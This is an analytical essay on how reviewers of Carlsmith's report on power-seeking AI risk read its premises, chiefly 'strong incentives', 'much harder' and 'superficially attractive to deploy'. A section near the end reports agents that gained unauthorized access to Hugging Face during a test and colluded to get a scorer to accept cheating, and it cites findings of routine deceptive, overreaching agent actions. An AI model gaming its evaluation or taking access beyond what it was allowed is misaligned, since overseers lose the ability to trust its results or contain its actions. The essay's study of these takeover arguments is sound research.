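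In this example, the log shares used to compare reviewers fall outside the range of 0 to 100%. When both readers answer correctly, the low-bar reader's figure for Incentives is twice the other reader's, which adds 0.30 to the logarithm of the ratio between their products. The later premises subtract 0.20, leaving a total of 0.10, so Incentives has a log share of about 310% and the rest have about −210%. Agreeing on the wording of a premise with a large log share therefore might not remove much of the gap in the totals, because the later answers might change to compensate.

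This compensation might be visible in the published figures. If reviewers differed only in how high they set the bar for "strong" and adjusted correctly, those with low answers on Incentives should have higher answers later. Among the eight reviewers other than Thorstad with complete rows, the correlation between the logarithm of the Incentives figure and the logarithm of the product of the four later figures is about 0.1, close to zero. The reviewers may have set similar bars, or they may not have adjusted. General optimism or pessimism, which would push all of a person's answers in the same direction, could also have cancelled the effect. Eight people are too few to choose between these explanations.

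### The identification problem

A third reader is a sceptic who thinks incentives will probably be weak. The sceptic gives huge incentives 20%, moderate ones 20% and weak ones 60%, and puts the chance of catastrophe in those cases at 30%, 10% and 0%. With a low bar, this reader rates the Incentives premise at 40%. The total risk is 6% plus 2%, or 8%, so the later premises get 8% divided by 40%, or 20%.

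These answers are the same as the high-bar reader's. The high-bar reader expects incentives to be at least moderate but uses "strong" sparingly, while the sceptic uses the word freely but expects weaker incentives. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because both explanations predict the same data and more precise data of the same kind wouldn't tell them apart. If the form had defined "strong" to include moderate incentives, the high-bar reader would have moved to 80% and the sceptic would have stayed at 40%.

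To tell a difference of reading from a difference of belief, a questionnaire needs to ask for more than one number per premise. The easiest addition is to have readers write down what they took each premise to mean. This would reveal, for example, that a reader took a premise about incentives to require strong ones, but not how much that reading affected their answer. For that, we would also need to know the probability they give to moderate incentives, such as 40%.

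Readers can answer the original question, then answer again after seeing a version that states the threshold explicitly. The change in their answers directly measures the effect of the clarification, but people also change their minds for other reasons. Garfinkel had second thoughts about his total even though the wording had not changed. Some readers should therefore answer the original version twice, to show how much answers change without a clarification.

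The third option is to give a random half of the readers the original phrase and the other half the explicit one. Random assignment makes the two halves' beliefs similar on average, so a difference between their average answers is evidence that the wording affected the answers. This method doesn't require anyone to answer twice, but it can't be used to tell how any particular person read the phrase.

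A formula shows what these designs can measure. Let Y be the logarithm of a reader's answer to the original premise, and B the logarithm of the answer they would give to the explicit version. The difference, R = Y − B, is the shift due to their own reading. Across a group of readers,

Var(Y) = Var(B) + Var(R) + 2 Cov(B, R).

Var(B) is the substantive disagreement that remains when everyone judges the same claim, and Var(R) is the spread due to reading. The covariance is positive if people whose beliefs give them high answers also tend to read the premise in ways that raise their answers. With only one estimate per person, we can calculate only Var(Y). If everyone then re-estimates using the same reading, we have both Y and B for each person and can calculate every term, apart from noise caused by people changing their minds between estimates.

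Combining the two sets of beliefs with the two bars gives four possible readers.

| Answer to the Incentives premise | Low bar | High bar |
|---|---|---|
| Original beliefs | 80% | 40% |
| Sceptic's beliefs | 40% | 20% |

We can compare the answers on a base-2 logarithmic scale by counting how many times we must halve 80% to reach each one. The counts are 0, 1, 1 and 2, with a variance of 0.5. If everyone used the low bar, they would be 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.25. The shifts due to reading also have a variance of 0.25, and their covariance with the low-bar counts is zero, so belief and reading each account for half of the total variance.

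Randomising the wording provides less than this. Half the readers give an estimate of Var(Y) and the other half an estimate of Var(B), but subtracting one from the other gives Var(R) plus twice the covariance, which this method cannot separate. It would also need a far larger group than Carlsmith had. With six people in each half and roughly normally distributed answers on the log scale, one variance would have to be about seven times the other for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

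Even complete data won't always give a single answer to how much of a disagreement is interpretive. Suppose only two of the four readers reply, the one at 80% and the one at 20%. The variance is now 1, made up of 0.25 from belief, 0.25 from reading and 0.5 from the covariance, because the reader with the more sceptical beliefs also has the higher bar. Giving both readers the same bar would remove three quarters of the variance, and so would giving them the same beliefs.

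## What did reviewers take "strong incentives" to mean?

Carlsmith worded the Incentives premise in more than one way. In the introduction to his report, he predicts strong incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems. Near the end, where he gives the premise a probability, he writes only "build", and Open Philanthropy used that shorter version in its form. He opens his chapter on alignment by asking readers to grant "significant incentives" rather than strong ones.

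The missing "deploy" matters only if somebody would want to build an APS system without using it. A government might build one to find out whether a rival could. Anyone with a strong incentive to build and deploy a system also has a strong incentive to build it, so the version on the form is easier to satisfy, and a consistent reader should rate it at least as likely as the version with "deploy". The difference is probably small, because most of the value of such a system would come from using it. Carlsmith also seems to have had use in mind. When he explains his 65% for High-Impact Failures, he argues that the incentives in this premise would tempt some people to deploy misaligned systems.

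"Strong" causes more trouble. Carlsmith took some care to explain "incentives" but left the adjective alone.

### Flammable tables

If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the only or cheapest material to make them from, then in Carlsmith's sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer a fire-resistant one. He introduces this example in his chapter on incentives and repeats it in a footnote to the premise.

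The example shows that there can be an incentive to build an APS system even if nobody specifically wants an AI system that understands power. It is enough that customers want a system that can run a company's research, and that the cheapest one that can do it also plans and understands power. A reader who overlooked the example might ask whether buyers would pay extra for strategic awareness, and would probably give a lower figure.

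The example doesn't settle how strong the incentive has to be, since even a carpenter who sells one flammable table a year has an incentive of the right kind. In the chapter, people "will pay lots of money for tables", which hints at a big market, but in the footnote they simply buy tables. Both times, Carlsmith concludes that there are "incentives", without calling them "strong".

### Why expect APS systems at all?

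Carlsmith assumes that people will have strong incentives to automate work such as science, engineering and military strategy. He asks whether they will use APS systems for this, or whether AI without agentic planning or strategic awareness could do the same work. He gives three reasons for expecting APS systems.

He puts the most weight on usefulness. Planning helps most in complicated, unfamiliar settings with few chances for trial and error, and a lot of valuable work happens in such settings, including bringing a product to market or winning a war. Even a system that only answers questions might do better if it plans which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow. Strategic awareness helps a system deal with people and notice its options.

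The available techniques could also lead developers to use APS systems for tasks that don't strictly need them. It might be cheapest to train a general-purpose planner with a broad understanding of the world, then adapt it to many jobs for which there is little training data. Carlsmith adds that training a system on huge amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep the system ignorant of its strategic situation.

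His last reason is that planning and awareness may arise as by-products. Developers who train a system hard enough to predict text might end up with one that plans internally, and they might not be able to tell.

Carlsmith still left a 20% chance that the premise is false. People often argue that humans use a certain ability to do a task, so a machine will need it too, and he thinks such arguments have a poor track record. Driving might seem to call for a broad grasp of what is going on, yet the self-driving cars of 2021 had little of it. Companies might also get by with collections of specialised systems. One could propose business plans, another could forecast earnings, and a third could predict whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. (Such a collection might count as an APS system when taken together, in which case it would support the premise.)

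These doubts are about whether other kinds of AI could do the work instead, not about the size of the market. Carlsmith writes that where the premise is false, non-APS systems are "basically the only game in town". This is the closest he comes to setting a standard for "strong", and it is easy to meet. If APS systems did a tenth of the valuable work and non-APS systems did the rest, non-APS systems would not be the only game in town. The premise would then seem to be true, though a reader could reasonably deny that the incentives to build APS systems were strong.

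Carlsmith also mentions that somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, so the fact that someone builds one doesn't show that the incentives are strong.

### Eleven answers and three readings

Of the eleven reviewers who gave a figure for Incentives, six gave 80% or more, Levinstein gave 65%, Nanda and both anonymous reviewers gave 50%, and Thorstad gave 20%. Soares gave no figure at first, because the shorter version he rated leaves incentives out.

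Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Tarsney and Wallace all gave 80%, the same figure they had read in the report. Some of them may have adopted the number but understood the premise differently. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that people who disagree about a premise "may not have the same thing in mind", and this may also be true of people who agree.

At least three readings fit the words of the premise.

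| Reading | The premise is true if | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Any profitable use | Somebody could gain by building an APS system | The systems might cost more than they earn everywhere |
| Large spending | Companies or governments put large sums into building APS systems | Demand for AI might fall away |
| Advantage over other AI | APS systems do important work better or more cheaply than AI that is not APS | Simpler or more specialised systems might do just as well |

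A reader who requires only a profitable use would need quite unusual expectations to give a probability as low as 50%. On the comparative reading, 50% may just mean that the reader doesn't know which design will win. Two people with similar expectations could therefore give very different answers.

It is harder to show that reviewers did read "strong incentives" differently. The summary of the reviews lists each person's main objections, and few of them bear on this phrase. Anonymous 1 suggested that demand for machine-learning solutions might slow down, which would be a reason to doubt that spending will be large. Thorstad wanted more clarity about agentic planning and about how much strategic awareness the argument requires, but both points concern the meaning of "APS system" rather than "strong". The entries for Nanda and Levinstein don't mention incentives.

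The form favours the comparative reading. Just above the question, Open Philanthropy reminded reviewers that Carlsmith assumed strong incentives for automation in general, and that his reasons concerned planning and strategically aware systems "in particular". A careful reader would have compared these systems with other kinds of AI, but would still have had to decide how big an advantage counts as strong.

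Later writers have not set a threshold for "strong incentives" either. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restated Carlsmith's argument without the conditions that tie each premise to the earlier ones, but he kept the phrase as it was. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* combines the first two premises into the claim that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, will be agentic and strategically aware. That is a prediction about what people will build, and incentives don't guarantee it. Carlsmith himself notes that people have pursued human cloning and nuclear power less than a naive look at the incentives would suggest.

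### How Garfinkel and Carlsmith both reached 80%

Garfinkel and Carlsmith gave the premise the same probability for different reasons. This is the only case where we can compare two people's readings of it in detail, because Garfinkel explained his answers to Open Philanthropy and Carlsmith replied.

Garfinkel argued that, with enough experience, a system could learn any useful behaviour without planning, so he did not think that systems that plan are inherently more useful. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, plans by simulating sequences of moves, but a version without planning could match it after playing enough games. He allowed that this might be "a pedantic/semantic point". But he thought planning was more efficient. In many fields, developers couldn't realistically give a system enough real-world experience to do without simulations, so banning planning would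 make a given standard of performance far more expensive to reach. He therefore found "available techniques" the most compelling of the three reasons. He was unsure that planning would emerge as a by-product.

Carlsmith replied that some tasks basically require planning. He imagined a system that arrives on a new planet and has limited time to work out how to make a car from unfamiliar materials, so it can't learn by trial and error over millions of cars. The disagreement comes partly from their different concepts of planning.

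Most of the difference over the Incentives premise disappears if we avoid the word "useful" and ask instead whether, for many valuable tasks, developers would find it much cheaper to reach a given standard with systems that plan. Garfinkel and Carlsmith would both say yes, and on the flammable-tables usage that is enough for an incentive. Garfinkel counts the lower cost as a fact about techniques and Carlsmith counts much of it as usefulness, but the premise covers both.

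If Garfinkel had thought that an incentive required planners to be inherently more useful, he would presumably have given a much lower probability based on the same beliefs. Carlsmith's explanation of "incentives" seems to have prevented that misreading. Neither specified how much cheaper planning would have to be for the incentive to count as strong.

### The argument on LessWrong

In 2025, people argued openly about the premise in the comments under *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris argued that people who seek modest safety measures from AI companies face better-informed criticism than people who campaign for drastic restrictions. Yudkowsky replied that "moderates" had made some terrible forecasts, including Carlsmith's 5%, which he recalled as involving "only an 80%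 chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

Another commenter called this false as stated and pointed Yudkowsky to the premise and its footnote. The commenter wrote that strong incentives are not the same as somebody trying, and that "APS system" is a much narrower term than "agentic AI". Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The 80% looked absurd because his paraphrase had turned a claim about the strength of incentives into a claim that at least one person would act on them, which would take only one determined group.

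The critic thought an AI takeover could easily happen without strong incentives to build APS systems. They gave the premise itself a probability of about 90%, adding that this might depend a lot on what "strong incentives" means.

Someone else then offered to bet against the 90%. They proposed to call the incentives strong if people were spending more than $1 billion a year trying to build APS systems, a definition they thought Carlsmith would have accepted in 2021. They had trouble imagining any definition that the world didn't already meet, and suggested a third party could judge the bet.

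The critic had meant incentives far larger than $1 billion, at the time when APS systems become feasible rather than in 2025. They gave a very high probability to the claim that people would already pay over $50 billion for a strong APS system. Their remaining doubt was that, by the time anyone can build an APS system, a design that narrowly misses the definition might look more attractive, perhaps because it does the same work without an accurate model of what gaining power would do. After more thought, the critic moved to about 95%, though they still didn't consider 90% crazy.

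If we replace "strong" with specific sums of money, the dispute over the bet mostly disappears, because both people expected spending to exceed either sum. The doubt about rival designs remains, and it is a belief about technology. It is also the main reason for Carlsmith's own 20%, so at least some of the difference between his 80% and the critic's 95% looks substantive.

Even this doubt is partly about interpretation. The critic wanted to leave out cases where APS systems become attractive only long after other AI has made human intellectual work obsolete. Carlsmith's wording includes those cases if they happen by 2070.

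One commenter on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* was surprised by how little they could find in the paper, at least in a two-minute search, about what counts as "strong incentives". A longer search turns up the tables, the remark about curiosity and the "only game in town", but no amount of money or market share that would count as strong.

### What spending in 2026 can settle

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are together spending several hundred billion dollars on capital projects in 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. None of them budgets separately for "APS systems", but if 1% of their combined capital spending went towards building such systems, it would exceed $1 billion, and a fifth would exceed $50 billion.

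So AI spending has already satisfied the large-spending reading, as long as money spent on developing more capable AI agents counts as spending towards APS systems. The profitable-use reading also seems to be satisfied, under a similar assumption. Customers pay Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, billions of dollars a year, so they evidently expect to gain from using the models, whether or not Anthropic makes a profit.

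It is still unclear whether the incentives are strong on the comparative reading. Buyers may pay for an AI agent because it's the best product on sale, which doesn't show that a system without strategic awareness would have done worse. To find out, we would need to see both kinds compete for the same work. If developers can't make a capable system without also making it strategically aware, then by the flammable-tables rule, an incentive to build capable systems is also an incentive to build APS systems.

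The spending could even count against the premise. If today's leading models are APS systems, the hundreds of billions of dollars spent are evidence for it. But if they fall short of the definition, much of that money has gone into AI that is not APS, as we would expect early on if the premise were false.

The figures also can't show what a reviewer meant several years ago. Nanda's 50% looks too low if he was thinking of total spending, but defensible if he was thinking of an advantage over other AI. The choice makes only a modest difference to his product, as this premise's small log share suggests. If he had answered 90% and kept his other answers, his product would have risen from 9% to about 16%. The same answer would have raised Thorstad's product from 0.000022% to 0.0001%.

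## What did "much harder" and "superficially attractive to deploy" require?

Reviewers' answers on Alignment Difficulty ranged from 0.1% (Thorstad) to 80% (Anonymous 1), and Soares gave 95% on a similar premise. Alignment Difficulty contributed more than any other single premise to Kokotajlo's gaps with Garfinkel and Thorstad.

This premise, also the longest of the six, is that aligned APS systems will be "much harder" to develop than misaligned ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". A reader has to make at least five choices about what it means before judging it. In the table, the strict reading is the one that makes the premise harder to satisfy, so it can lower a consistent reader's credence but not raise it.

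| What the reader has to decide | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| How big a difference is "much harder"? | Alignment takes several times as much work | Alignment takes noticeably more work, perhaps 30% |
| Harder than what: how good must the aligned system be? | Any aligned APS system will do, even a slow or expensive one | It must be able to compete with misaligned systems |
| What makes a system PS-misaligned? | It makes a serious bid for power | It seeks power in any unintended way, on any input it receives |
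| Who has to find the misaligned system attractive? | Most leading developers | One group that is able to deploy it |
| On what evidence? | It passes their tests and looks safe | They may know it is dangerous and want it anyway |

Small differences on each row can compound. If each strict reading cuts the overall probability by a fifth, someone who chooses the strict reading all five times will give about a third of the answer that the loose readings would produce (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They would say 25% instead of 75%, for example, even with the same beliefs.

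### How much harder, and than what?

Carlsmith argued that it is generally easier to build a technology that does a job than one that does the job and also meets a safety standard. For example, it's easier to build a plane that can fly at all than one that flies reliably in many conditions. If so, we should expect aligned systems to be at least somewhat harder to build, and whether the premise is true depends on what counts as "much" harder.

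Garfinkel accepted this in principle, but he told Open Philanthropy that some failures are much less natural than others. Anyone can make exploding trousers by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers will produce an explosion by accident. He thought it was an open question whether a useful AI system that is very unlikely to kill everyone is more like a plane that doesn't crash or like trousers that don't explode. Carlsmith liked the example and replied that if power-seeking turns out not to be a natural failure for systems that plan and understand power, "things are really looking up". They both understood the comparison but had different expectations about AI, so this part of their disagreement is substantive.

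Alignment could be very difficult and the premise still false, if building misaligned systems that are attractive to deploy is difficult too. That could happen if misaligned systems usually misbehave so openly that nobody wants them. The two tasks would also be closer in difficulty if developers had to learn how to control a system's goals before they could make it capable. According to the published summary, Wallace suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with knowing how to build APS systems at all, and Anonymous 1 similarly thought that greater capabilities may require better control over AI decision-making. Wallace gave the premise 30% and Anonymous 1 gave it 80%, and the summary doesn't include a reason for the difference.

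The premise also leaves open how useful the aligned system has to be. In a reply on Aschenbrenner's form for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith imagines that people can align only weaker systems, or can do it only with costly extra training and tight restrictions on use, so misaligned systems outcompete the aligned ones. On the strict reading, people in this scenario have managed to build aligned APS systems, perhaps without much difficulty, but on the loose reading they have failed, because nobody can build an aligned system that can compete. Carlsmith was mainly interested in alignment methods that stay competitive as AI becomes more capable, which favours the loose reading.

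In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares measures the difficulty of alignment against the time available to solve it. He writes that alignment need not be "all that hard" for the premise to be "true-enough-to-kill-us", only hard enough that nobody manages it between when the first team has a sufficiently capable system and when somebody deploys one. He compares the hope that alignment will be easy to a programmer's hope that their code won't have bugs.

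Suppose alignment adds six months to a five-year project. Few people would call 10% more work "much harder", but it's too much if developers have only three months before someone deploys a misaligned system. If they have ten years, they might solve a problem that triples the work. Measuring difficulty against the time available therefore makes readers who expect little time more confident that alignment is "much harder", and can make those who expect more time less confident.

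Carlsmith expected developers to have more time than Soares expected. He thought they would spend years working with systems advanced enough for them to learn about the real problem. He also expected long delays between developing a system and using it widely, as with self-driving cars and electricity. He attributed these delays mainly to bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology, and didn't assume that everyone would be careful about alignment. Soares thought that getting much more time would take a huge coordination effort, which he considered our civilisation incapable of organising. Because their forecasts differ, the two would still disagree if the premise specified a measure of difficulty.

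The choice of measure does affect which catastrophes the argument covers, though. Carlsmith thought his premises might miss some futures in which alignment is easy but "we mess up anyway". A reader who measures difficulty by the amount of work could count the six-month example as one of those futures, while a reader who uses Soares's measure would count it as covered by the argument.

### One lapse or a serious bid for power?

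Under the definition, a single lapse of any size makes a system practically PS-misaligned, so practical PS-alignment is a very demanding standard for a system with many users. If each input carries a one-in-a-million chance of a lapse, and the inputs are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in a million inputs is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. After ten million inputs, it is above 99.99%.

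Garfinkel noticed this problem and wrote beside his 15% that he was "a little unsure what counts as PS-misaligned", since some cases might be mild or benign, and that he was "assuming some minimum level of seriousness". He didn't say what the minimum was, but assuming one made his reading stricter. On the literal definition, his answer should have been 15% or more.

This may explain part of the difference between his 15% and Carlsmith's 40%, but it shouldn't have much effect on his total. Suppose he would have given 30% on the literal definition, with the extra 15 points all coming from mild cases. Those cases wouldn't cause a trillion dollars of damage, so his answer to High-Impact Failures should fall from 50% to 25%. The two answers multiply to 7.5% either way. If he adjusted his later answers to match, the minimum he assumed explains very little of why his total is about a twelfth of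 Carlsmith's.

His other comments suggest that he also had different beliefs about AI. He found this part of Carlsmith's report the least convincing, especially the claim that if an APS system's objectives cause it to misbehave on some inputs, it will very likely seek power on some inputs too. He imagined using human feedback to train a system to avoid violence and stay away from fire exits. The training building has only one fire exit, so the system learns to avoid that particular door. In a new building, it remains peaceful but sometimes walks through fire exits, so it is misaligned without seeking power.

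Garfinkel expected trainers to penalise coercion and violence consistently, so a system would have to draw a wildly wrong lesson from its training to end up trying to conquer the world. He thought that if training gradually pushed a helpful assistant in that direction, the assistant would first make clumsy attempts that people would notice and correct. He was less sure about systems that plan, because they might work out dangerous strategies internally, where developers couldn't see them.

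Carlsmith replied that he was less worried about trainers rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour from a system that was behaving well only so that it could gain power later. He agreed that training directly against power-seeking might work, and called this one of his main sources of optimism.

We can state their disagreement without the term "PS-misaligned" by asking how likely a system trained with consistent penalties for coercion is to still make a serious bid for power when it gets the chance. Garfinkel seems to think this is considerably less likely than Carlsmith does, although the comparison is less certain because they have different concepts of planning. Some of the gap between 15% and 40% would probably remain even if both used the same minimum.

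### Would people deploy a system that looked dangerous?

The number of groups able to deploy a system matters a lot if only one of them has to find it attractive. If twenty groups each have an independent 5% chance of wanting to deploy a particular misaligned system, there is a 64% chance that at least one wants to and a near-zero chance that most do.

Garfinkel seems to have thought one group was enough. In his summary of the argument, he wrote that as more groups make their own decisions, one of them is more likely to misjudge the danger or have extreme preferences. Lifland thought that dividing the argument into these premises made it hard to account properly for the number of groups. In his view, the premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity, when they should ask how likely we are to reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system.

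The premise is ambiguous about what the decision-makers know. "Superficially" suggests that the system looks safe but isn't, and according to the form, decision-makers might not know it is misaligned. But "anyway" suggests that they might have noticed a problem and still deployed the system.

Carlsmith meant "superficially attractive to deploy" to cover deployment by people who know about the danger. He told Aschenbrenner to imagine superintelligent chimps that are very useful to humans when given the right incentives, but want food and entertainment for themselves. He expected some people to use the chimps even if they recognised that the chimps would sometimes seek power in unwanted ways. Garfinkel said that Carlsmith's discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed his views more than any other part of the report. So a narrow reading of "attractive" probably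 doesn't explain Garfinkel's 15%.

Soares suspected that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith on this premise lay in the "superficially attractive" clause. He expected the period before deployment to be chaotic, and gave three examples:

- An AI system is drawing up plans to kill all humans. Its developers retrain it until the plans no longer show up, although critics warn that this will hide the behaviour without removing it.
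- People inside the organisation can see that the system is misaligned, but they have too little influence to stop the project.
- A team knows that its system isn't safe. A government already has a copy of the code and is using it recklessly, so the team decides that deploying its own version is less risky.

Soares argued that a system doesn't have to look very good in cases like these, because people feel forced to deploy it and will persuade themselves that it's fine. He expected the future to resemble *Catch-22*, a novel about bungling and absurdity in the Second World War, more than *Saving Private Ryan*, a film in which soldiers carry out a clear mission with honour. He cited the 2016 elections and the response to the coronavirus as evidence.

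Carlsmith found the government example "pretty imaginable" but was more doubtful about the first one. He expected the head of a leading AI company who saw a plan that literally involved killing everyone to do much more than order another round of training, though he was less sure about the reaction to subtler warning signs. He also pointed out that incompetence can make people too cautious. Many people are suspicious of nuclear power and cloning, and a small accident can cause a strong backlash.

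He suggested turning the disagreement into specific predictions, such as what people would do if they saw an AI system trying to kill someone. This works like Chalmers's test, because the question leaves out the words "superficially attractive". Soares and Carlsmith would still answer it differently, so they disagree substantively about how people behave.

Both men find the example with the government plausible, so it leaves a question of wording. Is a system "attractive to deploy" if its developers would rather not deploy it and do so only because a rival's version seems worse? Soares used the example to explain his 95%, so he evidently thought the premise covered it. Someone with the same forecast who thought the premise didn't cover it would give a lower probability.

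According to the published summary, Lifland thought the premises fail to cover futures in which people deploy systems that aren't even superficially attractive. How many such futures there are depends on what "attractive" means. If it describes any system that somebody chooses to deploy, the premise leaves out only accidental deployments. If it describes only systems that look safe, the premise also leaves out a team that deploys an unsafe-looking system because a reckless government makes it feel forced to.

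The omission can't have changed Lifland's own estimate much. He gave 30% for the six premises and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. Even if unattractive systems accounted for that whole gap, including them would multiply his estimate by 1.33 at most.

### What could Thorstad have meant by 0.1%?

Thorstad's answer is 150 times lower than Garfinkel's, but none of his objections in the published summary concerns "much harder" or "superficially attractive". He had questions about the definition of an APS system, was sceptical about permanent disempowerment, and wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different goals will tend to seek power.

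Thorstad returned to that claim in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that we can infer from this what an agent will do. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An agent that does seek some power might also stop far short of the amount that would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's argument depends on agents that would go that far, and Thorstad doesn't think anyone has shown that we should expect them.

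He makes a similar point about the word "misaligned". A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, and that wouldn't surprise him. But he thinks the argument needs a much stronger sense of the word. The system might care far too little about humans losing power, for instance, or value some other goal so highly that achieving it outweighs the harm.

Thorstad doubts that developers will build systems this misaligned, partly because language models already understand moral instructions well. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

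On the literal definition, 0.1% would be an extraordinary answer, because the reader would have to be almost certain that developers can build a system that never makes an unintended attempt to gain power about as easily as an attractive one that does. The answer is easier to understand if the reader counts only misalignment on the scale that Thorstad describes and doubts that it will happen. The paper therefore suggests that his low figure could reflect both a very strict reading and real scepticism that AI systems will seek that much power.

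But the paper doesn't show how Thorstad read the premise in 2021. It came out five years later, gives no probabilities for the premises, and relies partly on models that didn't exist when he filled in the form. It also takes the premises from a version Carlsmith published in 2025, which uses "aligned" and "misaligned" in place of the longer terms about power-seeking. The system that overvalues green tea is misaligned in the 2025 sense, but on the 2021 form it would be PS-misaligned only if it also sought power.

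The 2026 paper also drops the conditions that link each premise to the earlier ones, as Thorstad did in 2024. If he had also ignored them when he filled in the form, his 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty would include his doubts about Timelines and Incentives. He gave those two premises 75% and 20%, which multiply to 15%. If Alignment Difficulty can be true only when both of them are, his conditional answer should have been 0.1% divided by 15%, or about 0.67%. His total would then rise from 0.000022% to about 0.00015%, which is still roughly 1/300,000 of Kokotajlo's product.

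We have no evidence that Thorstad made this mistake. A footnote in the 2026 paper explains that Carlsmith's premises are conditional and that Thorstad has changed them, so he clearly understood the difference by then.

### Does the Hugging Face break-in count?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents were involved in unsanctioned activity during the week in question, and that agents worked together for days to get the test's scorer to accept cheating. Suppose for now that these agents were APS systems.

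Under the loose reading of "PS-misaligned", the break-in counts if access to another company's computers is a form of power. The agents gained access nobody meant them to have, apparently because they prioritized getting credit for the test over solving it honestly. The break-in probably also meets Garfinkel's minimum level of seriousness, since breaking into a company is not mild or benign.

The break-in doesn't meet the standard in Thorstad's later paper, because an agent can cheat to get a better score without being willing to disempower humanity for it. METR (2026) drew a similar distinction in a report written before the case became known. It found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to complete them, but METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The break-in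 looks more like overreaching on a hard task than an attempt to gain lasting power.

The premise is about how systems would behave "if deployed", and OpenAI was only testing these agents. If deployment means releasing a system to users, the break-in is evidence of what the agents might do later, but not yet a case of a deployed system seeking power. On a looser reading, agents that can affect another company's computers are already operating in the real world. Carlsmith leaned toward this reading when he told Soares that operating in the real world might not be a single irreversible switch, because developers extend a system's reach gradually and learn from what goes wrong.

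OpenAI found the agents attractive enough to run in a test, but running a test isn't a decision to deploy them. If a company released the same agents now without fixing the problem, the agents would satisfy only the loose reading of "attractive", because the company would already know what they had done.

The break-in can't settle whether alignment is "much harder" on any reading. It shows that a developer built agents that sought unauthorized access, but not how much more work it would have taken to build equally capable agents that didn't. If another week of training would have been enough, the case is weak evidence for the premise even on the loose reading, but if OpenAI would have needed several more years, it supports the strict reading too.

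## Did the reviewers have the same kind of AI system in mind?

The first four premises all refer to APS systems, and the last two are about the power-seeking and disempowerment that those systems cause. A reviewer who pictures a different kind of system is therefore answering a slightly different question for each of the six premises.

This doesn't have to change the total much, because the later answers can offset it, as they can when readers set different thresholds for "strong". Someone who counts only systems able to take over the world might answer 40% for Timelines and 20% for the other five premises together, which gives a total of 8%. If they also counted weaker planning systems, which they don't expect to cause a catastrophe, they might answer 80% and 10%, which also gives 8%.

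Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar for capability. He wanted properties that a system must have to be dangerous, and he doubted that any threshold would include all the dangerous systems and no others. He told readers to remember, when giving overall probabilities, that some APS systems might not be very threatening. A reviewer who pictured a superintelligence would tend to give a lower probability for Timelines and higher probabilities for the later premises.

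The Alignment Difficulty premise can upset this balance. Weak APS systems could be easy to align even if strong ones are not, so a reader who includes the weak ones might reject the premise. The six-premise argument would then leave out catastrophes caused by strong systems, and this reader's total would be lower than that of a reader who counts only strong systems, even if both consider AI equally dangerous.

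### Two concepts of planning

In his summary of the argument for Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel described planning as running internal simulations that help a system perform well. Carlsmith had only a small reservation about this wording, but Garfinkel's later comments showed a bigger difference.

Garfinkel defines planning in terms of a system's policy, the rule that links each input to an action. A system can improve its policy by trying things in the real world and learning from the results, or by using a simulation to predict the results. Garfinkel calls the second method planning when the simulation seems to be inside the system. He counts AlphaGo's simulated moves as planning, but not the practice of Dactyl, a robot hand that handled a Rubik's cube in a simulated world, because that simulation feels external.

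Carlsmith was thinking about how a system makes a particular decision. His standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, who predicts what each option would lead to and chooses on that basis. This counts as planning even if the person would do exactly the same next time. His definition doesn't require a system to keep learning or be able to modify itself.

The two concepts lead to different conclusions about a feedforward network with frozen weights. Information passes through such a network once, layer by layer, from input to output. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and once they are frozen the network stops learning. Garfinkel didn't see how such a network could plan, however large it was or however long it had been trained. It can't use extra time to find a better answer, as a person might when working out a route for several errands. He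 therefore considered it "almost certainly wrong" that planning tends to emerge in anything that developers optimise hard enough.

Carlsmith replied that the network could simulate the effects of several actions on the way from input to output and then choose between them. He would call that planning, and he expected many others to agree.

In the comments under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Kokotajlo suggested that if developers kept enlarging AlphaGo's network and training it for longer, it would eventually do something like a search internally, even without the separate search procedure. Garfinkel thought he would probably disagree. He wrote that feedforward networks can't plan in the strict sense, though they conceivably could in a looser sense if they had a huge number of layers, far more than eight. Another commenter doubted that so many layers would be needed,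 because developers can train a network without search to gain much of the benefit that search provides.

Carlsmith then distinguished "Joe-planning", in which simulations help determine what the system does, from "Ben-planning", in which they also leave it with a better policy. To tell them apart, he proposed giving a system the same problem twice and asking whether the simulations it ran the first time could improve its second attempt. He took the potential for such improvement to be necessary for Ben-planning but not for Joe-planning.

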